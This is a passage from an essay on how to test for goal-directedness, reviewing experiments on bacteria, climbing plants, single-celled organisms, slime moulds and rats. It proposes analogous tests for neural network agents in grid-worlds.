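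A fixed external gradient can also fail by trapping the cell that follows it. *"Self-Assisted" Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments* simulates a maze in which the attractant diffuses through the walls. A cell that follows the gradient precisely gets stuck in corners where the gradient points into a wall. It has to move against the gradient for a while to escape, so following feedback precisely doesn't guarantee that a cell will reach its goal.

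### Peas, beans and poles

The growing tips of climbing plants move in circles or irregular loops, a movement that Charles and Francis Darwin named circumnutation. A shoot moving this way will eventually hit a nearby pole, even if it has no information about where the pole is. Reaching a pole is therefore not evidence of steering. To demonstrate steering, researchers have to show that the pole affects the shoot's movement before the plant touches it.

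In 2019, Silvia Guerra and colleagues at the University of Padua used infrared cameras to track the tendrils of pea plants in three dimensions. Each plant grew with a thin support, a thick support, a photograph of a support, or no support. Plants with a real support turned their circling toward it, and their tendrils moved faster and opened wider for the thin support than for the thick one. Plants with a photograph or no support kept circling until they collapsed. *Motor cognition in plants* (Bonato, Castiello and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment and the group's later ones.

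When Guerra's group later lifted the support clear of the soil, leaving it within reach of the tendrils but not the roots, the peas failed to locate it and no longer adjusted their movements to its thickness. A photograph presumably gives the roots no signal either. This suggests a simpler explanation of the photograph result than the group's own, which was that peas can tell graspable supports from ungraspable ones. The lifted pole is also the best null baseline in this literature, because it shows how a pea behaves when it can bump into a pole but gets no root signal.

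The group next used poles whose buried and visible parts differed in thickness. When the pole was thin below ground and thick above, plants moved differently from those with a uniformly thick pole, and the difference matched the one seen with thin poles, so the buried part had set the movement. When the thicknesses were reversed, the researchers found no difference in movement from plants with a uniformly thin pole. They suggest that a plant prepared for a thick pole can easily grasp a thin one. This is possible, but the root explanation did not require this result, and only one of the two mixed poles showed an effect of the buried part.

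The cue that roots detect is apparently another proxy. Bonato and colleagues point out that roots also meet rocks, which provide nothing for a tendril to climb, and infer that plants must have some way to adjust when the two sources conflict. An experimenter could bury a stump with nothing above it and see whether the shoot leans toward it.

The evidence that peas correct their movements during the approach is weaker. They make more small secondary movements near thick supports, and the Padua group interprets these as adjustments like those a person makes when reaching for an awkward object. But thick supports may simply make growth jerkier. Moving the support after the approach has begun would test the claim directly, since a plant that steers should change course.

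Vicente Raja and colleagues (2020) studied common beans with and without a pole nearby. They analysed how regular, predictable and complex the shoots' movement was, which they took to be typical signatures of adaptive control, rather than the usual measures such as the size and shape of the loops. The movement differed on these measures when a pole was present. This suggests that beans respond to a pole at a distance, but does not yet show that they head for it, because a shoot could circle more regularly near a pole without getting any closer. Lee and McShea's count of moves toward the goal would be a good way to test this on such recordings.

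The larger dispute is over how to describe these results. Bonato and colleagues write that an "intentional" component drives the peas' movements. Later in the same review, they offer what they call a parsimonious explanation, in which the plant restores its internal balance without representing anything. The measurements don't favour the first account over the second. We would expect tendril speed to differ between thin and thick supports whether the plant had an intention or its growth hormones were responding to something in the soil.

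### Parts that compensate and fields that guide

Nagel sets a looser feedback requirement, that a system have independent parts that compensate for one another. The parts can preserve any condition G that a change in one of them would otherwise end.

*E. coli* meets this requirement. G is the resting activity of the receptors, attractant binding is the part that changes, and methylation is the part that compensates. Any level of binding is chemically possible with any level of methylation, and only the enzymes CheR and CheB connect the two. Mutants that lack both enzymes still sense the attractant but don't adapt to it.

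McShea (2023), in *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, objects that nobody has a principled way to separate such mechanisms from plain physical law, since an engine's speed governor obeys physics as much as a ball does. He is right about the governor, but the bacterial mutants suggest an experimental version of Nagel's distinction that avoids this problem. An experimenter can remove the link between binding and methylation while leaving both parts in place, but has no comparable way to disconnect the ball's position on the slope from the force that pulls it back.

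McShea's field theory holds that a field outside a goal-directed system guides it and is present wherever the system wanders. A sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched uses the earth's magnetic field, and its brain, however complex, contains no information about where the turtle is until the field supplies it. McShea offers the theory as an empirical claim about how such systems work, not as a definition. A car could in principle run with every turn of the wheel programmed in advance, but it would have no way to correct an error, so even the slightest one would send it off the road for good.

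McShea's account explains well why persistence needs a signal, but it fits the maze-solving amoebae less well. He requires a field to stay stable for a long time relative to the movement of the thing inside it, and the gradient in the maze exists only because the cells break down the attractant. In earlier work on the same process, *Self-Generated Chemoattractant Gradients*, Tweedy, Knecht and colleagues (2016) found that the gradient travels with the leading cells and that the cells behind them move without direction. Amoebae find their way through the maze when the attractant is cAMP, which they can break down, but not when it is a version they can't break down. The maze and the supply of attractant are the same in both cases, so even if they are external and stable enough to count as McShea's field, they don't explain the difference.

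The theory is also limited in explaining how goal-directedness begins. McShea grants that the same field can affect different things differently. A neon sign draws hungry drivers to a restaurant, draws moths to the sign itself, and keeps coyotes away. A network's checkpoints, like the drivers, moths and coyotes, all face the same surroundings, so whatever changes during training must be in the network's response.

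A version of the indestructible-cAMP control would measure that response. Suppose an agent in a grid-world sees the position of the marked square at each step. Testers can move the square partway through each of two otherwise identical runs, showing the agent the new position in one run and the old position in the other. The difference in success between the runs shows how much the agent relies on a current signal from the goal. An untrained network should show no difference on average, so it provides the null baseline. A network that has only memorised a route should also show no difference, however often it succeeds when the square stays put. Showing only that a feedback loop exists would not be enough, because the outputs of a network with random weights also depend on what it sees.

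### Goals that are missing or impossible

Scheffler objected that a missing goal-object sends no signals. A pea plant without a support is a biological example. It circles until it falls over, and most biologists would say it was searching for something to climb, although there were no signals from a pole to correct its course. A supporter of feedback can answer that the plant would have turned toward a pole if there had been one in the soil, and the Padua experiments largely support this.

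Douglas Ehring raised a harder version of the objection to accounts like Nagel's, using goals that are impossible to attain. Suppose someone spends years trying to build a perpetual-motion machine. We can't say that she would succeed if the missing object were supplied, because such a machine is impossible. Nor do her parts compensate to preserve the condition G, since G never holds.

The feedback test could require movement toward the goal instead of arrival. A thermostat whose heater is too weak to reach its setting of 20 degrees would then pass, because warming the room from 15 to 17 degrees brings it closer. This change doesn't help with perpetual motion, which nothing can get closer to achieving. It seems to be the goal of a person who seeks it because she has it in mind, and this is the representation that Okasha wanted to keep from Mayr's theory. Ehring's objection does little to weaken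 feedback as a test for cells or for agents in a grid-world, whose candidate goals are places or concentrations. It matters more for language models, which can be given a task that has no solution.

### The thermostat

A feedback criterion excludes the ball but includes the thermostat. When a room cools, the thermostat switches on the heater, which restores the temperature, and anyone can disconnect the thermostat from the heater. The device therefore satisfies both Nagel's conditions and the 1943 definition. One can accept that a thermostat is goal-directed, as the engineers of the 1940s did, or look for something that a bacterium has and a thermostat lacks.

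In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems into three classes by what happens to information inside them. Class I systems have no memory and pass their input on, perhaps amplified or weakened. Class II systems have an internal state, so their response depends on past inputs, but the rule for responding is fixed. In Class III systems, the system's own earlier outputs change the rule itself. Kagan and colleagues hold that a system must belong to Class III to be an agent, but that belonging to it is not sufficient.

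Their example of Class I is a thermostat. For Class II they use an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. For Class III they simulate a memristor that also adjusts its sensitivity to its recent activity, as biological receptors do. When they drove all three with a regular signal, the thermostat responded immediately and identically each time, the ideal memristor traced the same loop each time, and the adaptive memristor's loop drifted.

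The hierarchy is less clear than these results suggest. Kagan and colleagues put on/off thermostats in Class I but "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though engineers use both terms for the same thing. In their simulation, an external timer switches the thermostat regardless of its input, so it isn't regulating anything. The border between Classes II and III is also unclear. The ideal memristor's state changes with the current it has just let through, which is its output, so it seems to satisfy the equations given for Class III. Whether a slowly changing quantity belongs to the "state" or the "rule" depends largely on how the system is described, and methylation in *E. coli* could be counted as either.

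Kagan and colleagues place recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, in Class III. The main difficulty in applying this classification to networks in training is that the class follows from the design, so a recurrent network would be in Class III before any training.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine whether anything that regulates must have a model of its surroundings. They prove a theorem about when an observer can *interpret* a system as having beliefs. This differs from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Conant and Ashby did not establish that claim, because their proof covered only regulators that are not needlessly complicated. Researchers have since built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model.

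The observer first chooses a good set, meaning the combinations of system and surroundings that count as success. The system is a good regulator if there is some collection of these good combinations that it never leaves once inside. By the theorem, this is true exactly when the observer can assign a belief to each internal state of the system so that the beliefs change consistently with what the system does and senses, and always imply that its goal is being met.

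Their example of a good set is a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off, and the thermostat switches off at 22 and on at 20. Starting with the heater on at 20 degrees, the system cycles through four combinations: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. The observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. Under this interpretation, a thermostat in the "on" state should expect 21 or 22 next. If it senses 22, it switches off, and the belief attached to "off" includes 22. That belief also includes 21, which the sensor reading has just ruled out, but the theorem allows a system to forget.

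The proof also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so gets one belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They acknowledge that the observer chooses the good set and the boundary of the system, and that another observer could attribute other beliefs to it. The theorem can't serve as a criterion for goal-directedness because it starts from a goal that someone has already assigned.

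It would be worth measuring how far the attributed belief depends on the system's internal state. The doorstop's belief doesn't depend on it at all, and the thermostat's has two values. In *E. coli*, each resting level of methylation corresponds to a particular background concentration, so methylation can be read as a finely graded estimate of recent conditions. This reading goes beyond the proof, which covers only deterministic systems, because *E. coli* tumbles at random. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as more "intertwined" with her surroundings than the doorstop but give no scale for this. With one, testers could compare a network's checkpoints on the same task and the same good set, and look for the point at which its internal states begin to track the parts of the world that matter for success.

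## Learning, anticipation and choice in single cells and plants

A thermostat uses feedback, but it has only one way of warming a room and never changes it. We could exclude it by requiring that a system change its methods in response to experience, or weigh one option against another. Calvo and Baluška (2015), in *Conditions for minimal intelligence across eukaryota*, count learning, memory, decision-making and problem solving among the marks of minimal intelligence. They add that researchers must first rule out hard-wired instinct as a full explanation of the behaviour. This has proved difficult, so several well-known results are still disputed.

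### Four ways to avoid an irritant

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single cell that anchors itself to algae in ponds and sweeps food toward its mouth with hair-like cilia. In 1906 the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how it responds to repeated squirts of carmine powder. The cell bends away, then changes the beat of its cilia, then contracts onto its anchor, and finally breaks loose and swims off. If his description is right, the cell seems to keep trying to get clear of the powder, switching to another method when one fails.

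In 1967 Reynierse and Walsh reported that they could not reproduce the sequence. They had used *S. coeruleus* because they could not obtain *S. roeseli*. *S. coeruleus* prefers to swim, and it swam away as soon as the powder arrived. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena repeated the work with *S. roeseli* in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote* (2019). Carmine rarely had any effect, so they used pulses of plastic beads in a solution of sodium azide, a poison.

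Few of the 70 cells went through the whole sequence, but the order was far from random. Of the 44 cells that contracted and showed one of the milder responses (bending or a change of ciliary beat), 40 showed the milder response first. If neither order were favoured, we would expect about 22 to do so, with a standard deviation of 3.3. All 44 cells that detached had contracted beforehand.

This supports Jennings's description more strongly than his interpretation. Dexter and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether a cell was reacting to the arrival of a pulse, its length, or a possible build-up of azide over several pulses. If the dose kept rising, a cell with no memory that bends at a low dose and contracts at a higher one would produce the same order of responses. Dexter and colleagues also set aside no control period for each cell, although only 10 of the 70 cells did anything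 that would have counted as a response during the varying time before the first pulse.

In the last step, the cell either contracts again or detaches. If it detaches with a fixed probability p after each contraction, the share of cells still attached after k contractions is (1 − p)^k. The data for the 44 cells fit this curve with p = 0.50, so Dexter and colleagues compare the decision to a fair coin toss.

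That fit leaves out the 26 cells that never detached while the camera was running. In a recount of the published sequences that includes them, 25 of the 69 cells that contracted at least once left after the first contraction, 9 of the 33 that contracted a second time left after the second, and 3 of the 18 that contracted a third time left after the third. The chance of leaving is therefore probably not one half each time, and it seems to fall with each contraction, perhaps because the cells most inclined to leave go early. Whether the chance is constant or falling, the last step provides no evidence of learning from failure, because a cell that had registered that contracting wasn't working should become more likely to leave.

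### Getting used to a tap

*S. coeruleus* contracts when jolted, but stops contracting if the jolts continue. This is habituation, a weakening of the response to a repeated stimulus, and it makes sense for a cell that can't feed while contracted. Rajan, Makushok and colleagues found that habituated cells still contract when the stimulus is strong, which shows that they aren't too exhausted to contract.

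Habituation requires very little machinery. Suppose a substance x builds up inside a cell by 0.1 with each tap, and a fifth of it breaks down before the next. Let the response be the strength of the tap minus x. With taps of strength 1, the response falls from 1 to 0.92, then to 0.86, and levels off at 0.6. A tap of strength 2 at that point produces a response of 1.6. If the taps stop, x breaks down and the response recovers. Engineers call this a leaky integrator, and it resembles the methylation that lets *E. coli* adapt to a steady concentration. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) describes minimal genetic circuits that would give cells habituation and its opposite, sensitisation, in which a response grows stronger.

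Real *Stentor* also retains some trace of habituation after its responses recover. In 1969 David Wood found that cells whose responses had recovered after a rest habituated faster the second time. UCSF's *No brain required* (2026) attributes the learning to molecular machinery like that of neurons. But the resemblance is incomplete, because the study behind that account, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), found that drugs that block protein synthesis speed up habituation, contrary to their effect in animals.

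Habituation is weak evidence of a goal, whatever its mechanism turns out to be, because the cell gives the same response less often rather than finding a new way to reach a goal.

### The wire and the bacteria

In associative learning, an organism learns that one event signals another. In Pavlov's version, a neutral stimulus such as a bell comes to trigger a response because it reliably precedes something that matters to the organism, such as food. This is closer to goal-directedness, because an organism that learns new signals can pursue an old goal in new surroundings.

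Beatrice Gelber, a psychologist, reported learning in the single-celled *Paramecium* in 1952. She repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture for 15 seconds at a time, and for every third dip she coated it with bacteria, which *Paramecium* eats. After training, more cells clung to the clean wire than before. Untrained cells and cells exposed only to a clean wire showed no such change.

But neither control group had received the bacteria. Donald Jensen argued that the cells were gathering around bacteria that had come off the wire, and he found large numbers of bacteria near the wire after training. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the slide between trials and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria. Katz and Deterline then repeated Gelber's experiment and got the same effect, but it disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously before a further test.

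Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) defend Gelber in *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*. They suggest that the cells learned from the stirring that the wire no longer signalled bacteria, much as an animal stops responding to a bell if food comes just as often without it. They also quote an earlier reviewer's remark that a rat that was "well shaken" right after training might not run its maze either.

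The remark is fair, because Katz and Deterline had no control for the effects of shaking. The suggestion about learning is less convincing. In the animal experiments the reward arrives repeatedly without the signal, whereas the *Paramecium* had only one episode of stirring to learn from. Leftover food explains the result more simply, and *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* accepts that explanation. Gershman and colleagues conclude that Gelber's experiments "convincingly demonstrated" conditioning, but I don't think they did. However, her finding that cells did not approach the wire in the dark is evidence against a purely chemical attraction. A cleaner test would move the trained cells into fresh fluid with a fresh wire, so that any memory would have to be inside the cells.

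Other early claims failed for similar reasons. One researcher paired light with electric shocks and found that *Stentor* then contracted in response to light alone. The researcher did not test cells that had received only the shocks, and shocks alone can make a cell respond more readily to any stimulus. In other experiments, *Paramecium* and *Stentor* became faster at escaping from the bottom of a narrow vertical tube. Hinkle and Wood later put the exit at the top for *Stentor*, and the cells still swam downward more often over time, so they had not learned the way out.

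Experimenters usually control for sensitisation, a general increase in reactivity, with an unpaired group that receives just as many of both stimuli but never together. Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979) used this control in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*. They paired a vibration with an electric shock, which made single cells jerk backward and spin. This response resembles what *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"* calls the avoiding reaction, a brief retreat and turn after hitting an obstacle. The cells increasingly reacted to the vibration before the shock came, while the unpaired group showed no sustained increase. This is the hardest of the older single-cell experiments to dismiss, because sensitisation and changes in the water should have affected both groups.

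Researchers have since reported conditioning in other cells. *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019) paired an electric field with an attractive peptide, and the amoebae's altered movement lasted 44 minutes on average. Gershman's group has now tested *S. coeruleus* itself. According to Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff*, the group gave cells a weak tap and then a strong one a second later, and repeated the pair every 45 seconds. After the first ten pairs, the cells were contracting in response to the weak tap, but this response faded with further pairs.

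We would also expect a rise followed by a fall if strong taps first sensitised the cells and habituation then took over. A control group given the same number of weak and strong taps, but with unrelated timing, would distinguish between the two explanations. If those cells respond to weak taps as much as the paired cells do, the response is not evidence that the cells learned from the pairing.

The criterion would be too broad even if the demonstration were sound. *Mimicking Pavlovian Conditioning with WSe2 Phototransistors* describes an electronic component in which light pulses stand for the bell, voltage spikes for the food, and any current above 150 billionths of an ampere, a threshold the researchers chose, for salivation. After the researchers present light and voltage together, light alone raises the current above that threshold. The device has learned an association in the behavioural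 sense, but it has no use for food, light or anything else.

### Slime moulds in mazes, in the cold and at the buffet

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould that spends part of its life as one giant cell with many nuclei. It spreads as a network of tubes through which its contents flow back and forth. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let it fill a maze, then put food at the two exits. The mould withdrew from the dead ends and kept a thick tube between the food sources. At one fork, where the routes were about 33 and 41 mm long, it kept the shorter one. At another, where they were 44 and 45 mm long, it showed no consistent preference.

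The usual explanation is mechanical. Flow through a tube is roughly proportional to the pressure difference and inversely proportional to the length, so the 33 mm tube starts with about 24 percent more flow than an equally wide one of 41 mm. Tubes with more flow widen, which increases the flow further, and tubes with less shrink. If D is a tube's capacity to carry fluid, L its length and Δp the pressure difference, a simple version of the model is

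dD/dt = D·Δp/L − D

The first term is the widening caused by flow and the second is decay. Because Δp is the same across both tubes, the shorter one always grows faster, or shrinks more slowly, without anything having to compare the two lengths. Unlike oil droplets in a maze, the slime mould rebuilds its own body to connect two foods, but a maze with a known shortest path is a poor test of choice because any process in which flow reinforces itself will tend to find that path.

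Anticipation seems to require more, because the organism must act before the signal arrives. Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues (2008) let the slime mould *Physarum* crawl along a narrow lane in warm, humid air and exposed it to three short spells of cooler, drier air at regular intervals, typically of about an hour. It slowed down during each spell. They then kept the air warm, and many of the slime moulds still slowed down when the fourth spell was due. After this periodic slowing had faded, a single cold spell could bring it back.

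Keeping the air constant was the right control because no external change could then trigger the slowdown. But a rhythm can continue after its cause stops, as a child's swing does after the last push. Saigusa and colleagues proposed a model in which the cell contains many chemical oscillators with different periods, and regular cold spells synchronise those with a matching period. This counts as memory and can prepare the cell for cold. The timing of the slowdown doesn't show whether the slime mould slows *in order to* avoid harm.

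The slime mould *Physarum* prefers rich food and avoids light. Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman (2011) offered it a patch with 5 percent food in the light and a patch with 3 percent food in the dark, and it chose each about equally often. Then they added a third patch, also in the dark but with only 1 percent food. The slime mould now favoured the 3 percent patch over the 5 percent one. Adding an inferior option, or decoy, has the same effect on the choices of people and other animals.

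Latty and Beekman concluded that *Physarum* judges options by comparing them. Their result shows that the slime mould doesn't just give each patch a fixed value and pick the highest. It is less clear that it weighs options in any richer sense. The patches draw on one shared flow of material, so a third patch could change how much reaches the other two without anything in the cell representing their quality. The result is a bigger problem for attributing a single consistent goal to the organism, because its preference between two unchanged options depends on what else is on offer.

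*Physarum* also habituates. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* reports that it learns to ignore unpleasant chemicals, and that a trained slime mould can pass this on to another by fusing with it. Sodium may be part of the mechanism. Salt-trained slime moulds take up the salt they have been crawling over, and untrained ones injected with it behave as if trained. So the memory may be a store of the substance the slime mould has learned to tolerate. This doesn't rule it out as a memory, since any memory needs a physical basis. But it brings the view of Gelber's critics, who located the trace of training in the water, closer to that of her defenders, who locate it in the cell.

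### Peas that gamble and mimosas that stop flinching

Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh (2016) tested whether pea plants respond to risk. They split each plant's roots between two pots with the same average supply of nutrients, which was constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was low, and more in the constant pot when it was high.

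Ecologists had predicted this pattern for foraging animals. A bird that will starve on a small, certain meal should choose a variable one, while a bird with enough food should choose the certain meal. The peas' behaviour fits this theory well and appears to depend on what the plant needs. But the pattern could also arise if each root responds only to the nutrients around it. In the invented figures below, growth rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off.

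| Average supply | Growth at constant supply | Growth at the two variable levels | Average growth in the variable pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 (supply 0) and 4 (supply 2) | 2 |
| 10 | 19 | 16 (supply 8) and 20 (supply 12) | 18 |

The variable pot gets more roots than the constant pot when supply is low and fewer when it is high, although no root has information about the other pot. A good control would grow all of a plant's roots in either variable or constant soil. If plants in poor, variable soil still grew more roots than plants in poor, constant soil, the plant need not be comparing anything. Evolution may well have shaped the growth curve because it handles risk well. The response would then have a function without the plant weighing its options.

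Monica Gagliano and colleagues (2014) looked for habituation in *Mimosa pudica*, which folds its leaves when disturbed. They repeatedly dropped potted plants about 15 cm onto a soft base, and the plants gradually stopped folding their leaves. Shaking the plants made them fold their leaves again, which the researchers took as evidence that the plants weren't exhausted. Plants tested about four weeks later still mostly kept their leaves open when dropped.

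Robert Biegler, a psychologist, objected in 2018 that the shaking may have been a stronger disturbance. A fatigued mechanism or a less sensitive sensor might still react to a strong stimulus but not a weak one. The same objection weakens the strong-tap test on *Stentor*. A more convincing test would use a second stimulus that untrained plants react to no more strongly than to a drop. The four-week retention is harder to attribute to fatigue, but damage or slow changes in growth could also last that long. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, reviews the debate and classifies the result as candidate habituation, which counts as potential evidence of minimal learning only if alternative physiological explanations can be ruled out.

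The strongest claim was that peas can learn by association. Gagliano and colleagues (2016) grew seedlings in Y-shaped tubes and trained them for three days with a fan and a blue light. For some plants the breeze came from the arm where the light was about to appear, and for others from the opposite arm. The researchers then tested the seedlings with the fan alone. Roughly two thirds grew into the arm where, based on their training, the light would have appeared. Control seedlings tested without a fan grew toward the arm that had last been lit.

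The design was clever because a simple attraction to moving air would explain only the choices of plants trained with fan and light together, and a simple aversion only those of the others. But the groups were small, and it can be hard to tell which arm a seedling has chosen when it wavers at the fork. A scorer who knows the predicted arm may unconsciously favour it.

Kasey Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with a larger sample and scorers who did not know how each plant had been trained. He found no evidence of learning. Gagliano and colleagues replied that his protocol was unsuitable for testing it. The objection is reasonable, because Markel's control seedlings did not reliably grow toward the last-lit arm as Gagliano's had. If the light had little effect on where the plants grew, they could hardly learn to treat a breeze as a signal for it. The replication is therefore weaker evidence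 against learning than its sample size suggests. However, it is still up to Gagliano's team to produce the effect again under blind scoring, and until someone does, there is no good reason to credit peas with associative learning.

### Intelligence without consciousness

The dispute over these experiments is part of a larger one about whether to call plants conscious or intelligent. In *Plants Neither Possess nor Require Consciousness* (2019), Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued that subjective experience needs a complex brain, and that claims of plant learning rest on weak evidence or loose analogies. Paco Calvo, Monica Gagliano, Gustavo Souza and Anthony Trewavas responded to this general position, though not point by point, in *Plants are intelligent, here's how* (2020). They define intelligence by what an organism does, above all by its ability to solve problems that affect its survival,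 and see no reason why intelligence should require neurons.

These positions are mostly compatible, since a pea could solve problems or have a goal without feeling anything. Taiz's arguments about brains would apply to goals only if having a goal required experience, which few of the criteria in biology assume. The two camps do disagree about the experiments. If peas learn by association, Taiz and colleagues are wrong about what plants can do, whether or not they are right about consciousness.

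Rosciglione takes a middle position. She is willing to consider minimal, non-conscious cognition in plants that integrate several signals according to context, select flexibly among alternative responses, use information beyond the immediate stimulus, and adjust as whole organisms in ways that a simple stimulus–response description can't capture. Some plants flower only after a cold winter, which is a well-established form of memory, but keeping a chemical trace of the past doesn't by itself imply cognition on this standard. Root growth toward nutrients could be a candidate if researchers can show flexible selection among responses.

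Her conditions are useful because each suggests an experiment. Her explanation of the dispute is less persuasive. She attributes it to different concepts of intelligence rather than conflicting observations, but her own table lists pea learning as disputed and not robustly replicated. Gagliano and Markel observed different things, and no definition of intelligence will reconcile their results. Her practical recommendations address that problem better. They include preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data), adequate samples, blind assessment, and experiments that test a cognitive hypothesis directly against a physiological one.

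It is unresolved whether methods developed for larger animals carry over to microorganisms, according to the notice for a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh on McGivernLab's *Events* page. The history of *Stentor* research gives one reason for doubt, because the 1967 experimenters got a false negative by testing the wrong species. This doubt doesn't excuse missing controls, since leftover bacteria are a problem at any scale.

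### Changing means with the weights held still

To pass the learning test, a checkpoint of a neural network must change its means within a run while its weights stay fixed. Changes made by training don't count, because the training procedure makes them from outside by adjusting the weights. Many networks can change their means within a run because they carry information forward in their internal activity or, for language models, in the text they have already processed.

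A grid-world test could place two doors between an agent and the marked square. After several successful runs, testers would lock the nearer door without making the lock visible, and let the agent's memory carry over between runs. An agent that adjusts its means should try the locked door, fail, and go to the other one sooner on later runs. A control agent would fail at doors equally often, but in an order unrelated to which door is locked. If the control agent switches doors just as often, failure has only made the agents wander more, as shocks may have made *Stentor* more reactive. An untrained network gives the null baseline.

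Testers can also separate an agent's memory from its surroundings completely, which neither Gelber's critics nor her defenders managed to do. They can reset the grid-world while keeping the agent's memory, or erase the memory while leaving the grid-world as it was. This matters for agents that work on real computers, where an earlier run may leave a file that helps a later one. If the agent still succeeds without its memory but fails without the file, it was relying on the file, which is the equivalent of the bacteria on the slide in Gelber's experiments. When a person or another model judges whether an agent "tried another approach", the judge should not know which checkpoint produced the record.

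A positive result would show when a network begins to use flexible means, which may not be when it becomes goal-directed. A checkpoint that always follows the marked square when the square moves, but never learns which door is locked, is using a current signal to reach a particular outcome. Requiring it to learn as well would exclude many of the cells and plants that most biologists call goal-directed. A network may also learn within a run that a red light precedes a locked door without using that information. What a system learns is evidence of a goal only if it changes how the system pursues the outcome, which animal psychologists test by making the outcome worthless.

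## Testing whether the outcome controls the behaviour

The strictest test of goal-directedness in regular use includes making the outcome worthless. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set out the test's logic in 1990. An action passes if it depends on both what the animal has learned about the action's consequences and how much the animal currently wants them. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes this as a belief and a desire that interact rationally. Experimenters can't observe a rat's beliefs, so they change the outcome's value, or whether the action produces it, and see whether the rat acts differently.

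### Spoiling the food

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews the standard experiment. Experimenters first train rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then give one group pellets separately from any lever pressing and inject those rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, so they come to dislike the pellets (*outcome devaluation*). A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on different days. Then all the rats can press the lever again, though it no longer delivers anything. If they were pressing to get pellets, the devalued group should press less than the controls, and after moderate training it usually does.

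*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* gives a typical timetable. On each of three days, the rats received 40 free rewards, about one every 30 seconds, and then an injection of lithium chloride or, for the controls, salt water. A day later, they had a ten-minute lever test without rewards. The day after that, they could earn the food again for 15 minutes, so the experimenters could check whether the devalued group no longer wanted it.

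The main test has to withhold the food because a rat that presses a lever and gets a pellet it dislikes can learn during the test to stop pressing. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to dislike sucrose pellets pressed as much as the controls when pressing produced no pellets, and pressed less only once it produced pellets again. From the rewarded session alone, the experimenters could easily have mistaken a habit for a goal-directed action.

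A formula shows what each manipulation changes. Let V be the present value of the outcome O. What the rat gains by pressing in a given second is roughly

gain = [P(O | press) − P(O | no press)] × V

Suppose that pressing raises the chance of a pellet from 0 to 0.05 and that a pellet is worth 1, so the gain is 0.05. If illness changes V to −1, the gain becomes −0.05. A rat that combines the two parts will stop pressing. A rat that has only stored the number 0.05 for "press" will carry on, because it has never pressed the lever and received a bad pellet, which would change that number. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes how theorists identify the first strategy, model-based control, with goal-directed action and the second, model-free control, with habit.

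*Contingency degradation* changes the bracket but not V. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which experimenters start delivering the same food whether or not the animal acts. If a pellet is just as likely without a press, the gain from pressing is zero, and animals press less even though the pellets are as good as before. An omission schedule makes the bracket negative, because pressing cancels or delays the food.

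### When an action becomes a habit

An animal can pass this test early in training and fail it later. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), Manusky, Green and colleagues trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate- or vanilla-flavoured drink. In the last phase of training, one group spent two days on a schedule that made a reward available about every 30 seconds, and the other group spent seven. The experimenters then tested each mouse after it had drunk as much as it wanted of the flavour it had been earning, and again after it had done the same with the other flavour. The two-day group pressed less when they had filled up on the flavour they had been earning, while the seven-day group pressed about equally in both tests. When the experimenters then delivered a drink every 20 seconds, but restarted the wait each time a mouse pressed the lever, the seven-day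 group pressed more than the two-day group and got fewer drinks.

Using two flavours helps answer an objection from Rajcic and Søgaard, who ask how anyone could tell whether a mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. The mice had eaten before both tests, so hunger doesn't explain why the lightly trained ones pressed less in one of them; they were pressing for a particular flavour. Devaluation can distinguish any two goals that an experimenter can devalue independently, though that doesn't cover every conceivable pair.

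The amount of training needed to produce a habit varies widely. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough when rats have continuous access to the lever. In another of his group's experiments, where pressing paid off only during a 30-second tone, rats still passed the test after about 1,054 presses. The difference seems to depend on how predictable the reward is. Rats that earned a pellet during every tone formed a habit, while rats that earned one during only half the tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to their actions once the reward is certain. But when the cue was the lever sliding into the box, habits formed under both conditions, so predictability can't be the whole explanation.

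Some rats never seem to form a habit. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol were, as a group, still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes many other studies in which extensive training did not make actions habitual.

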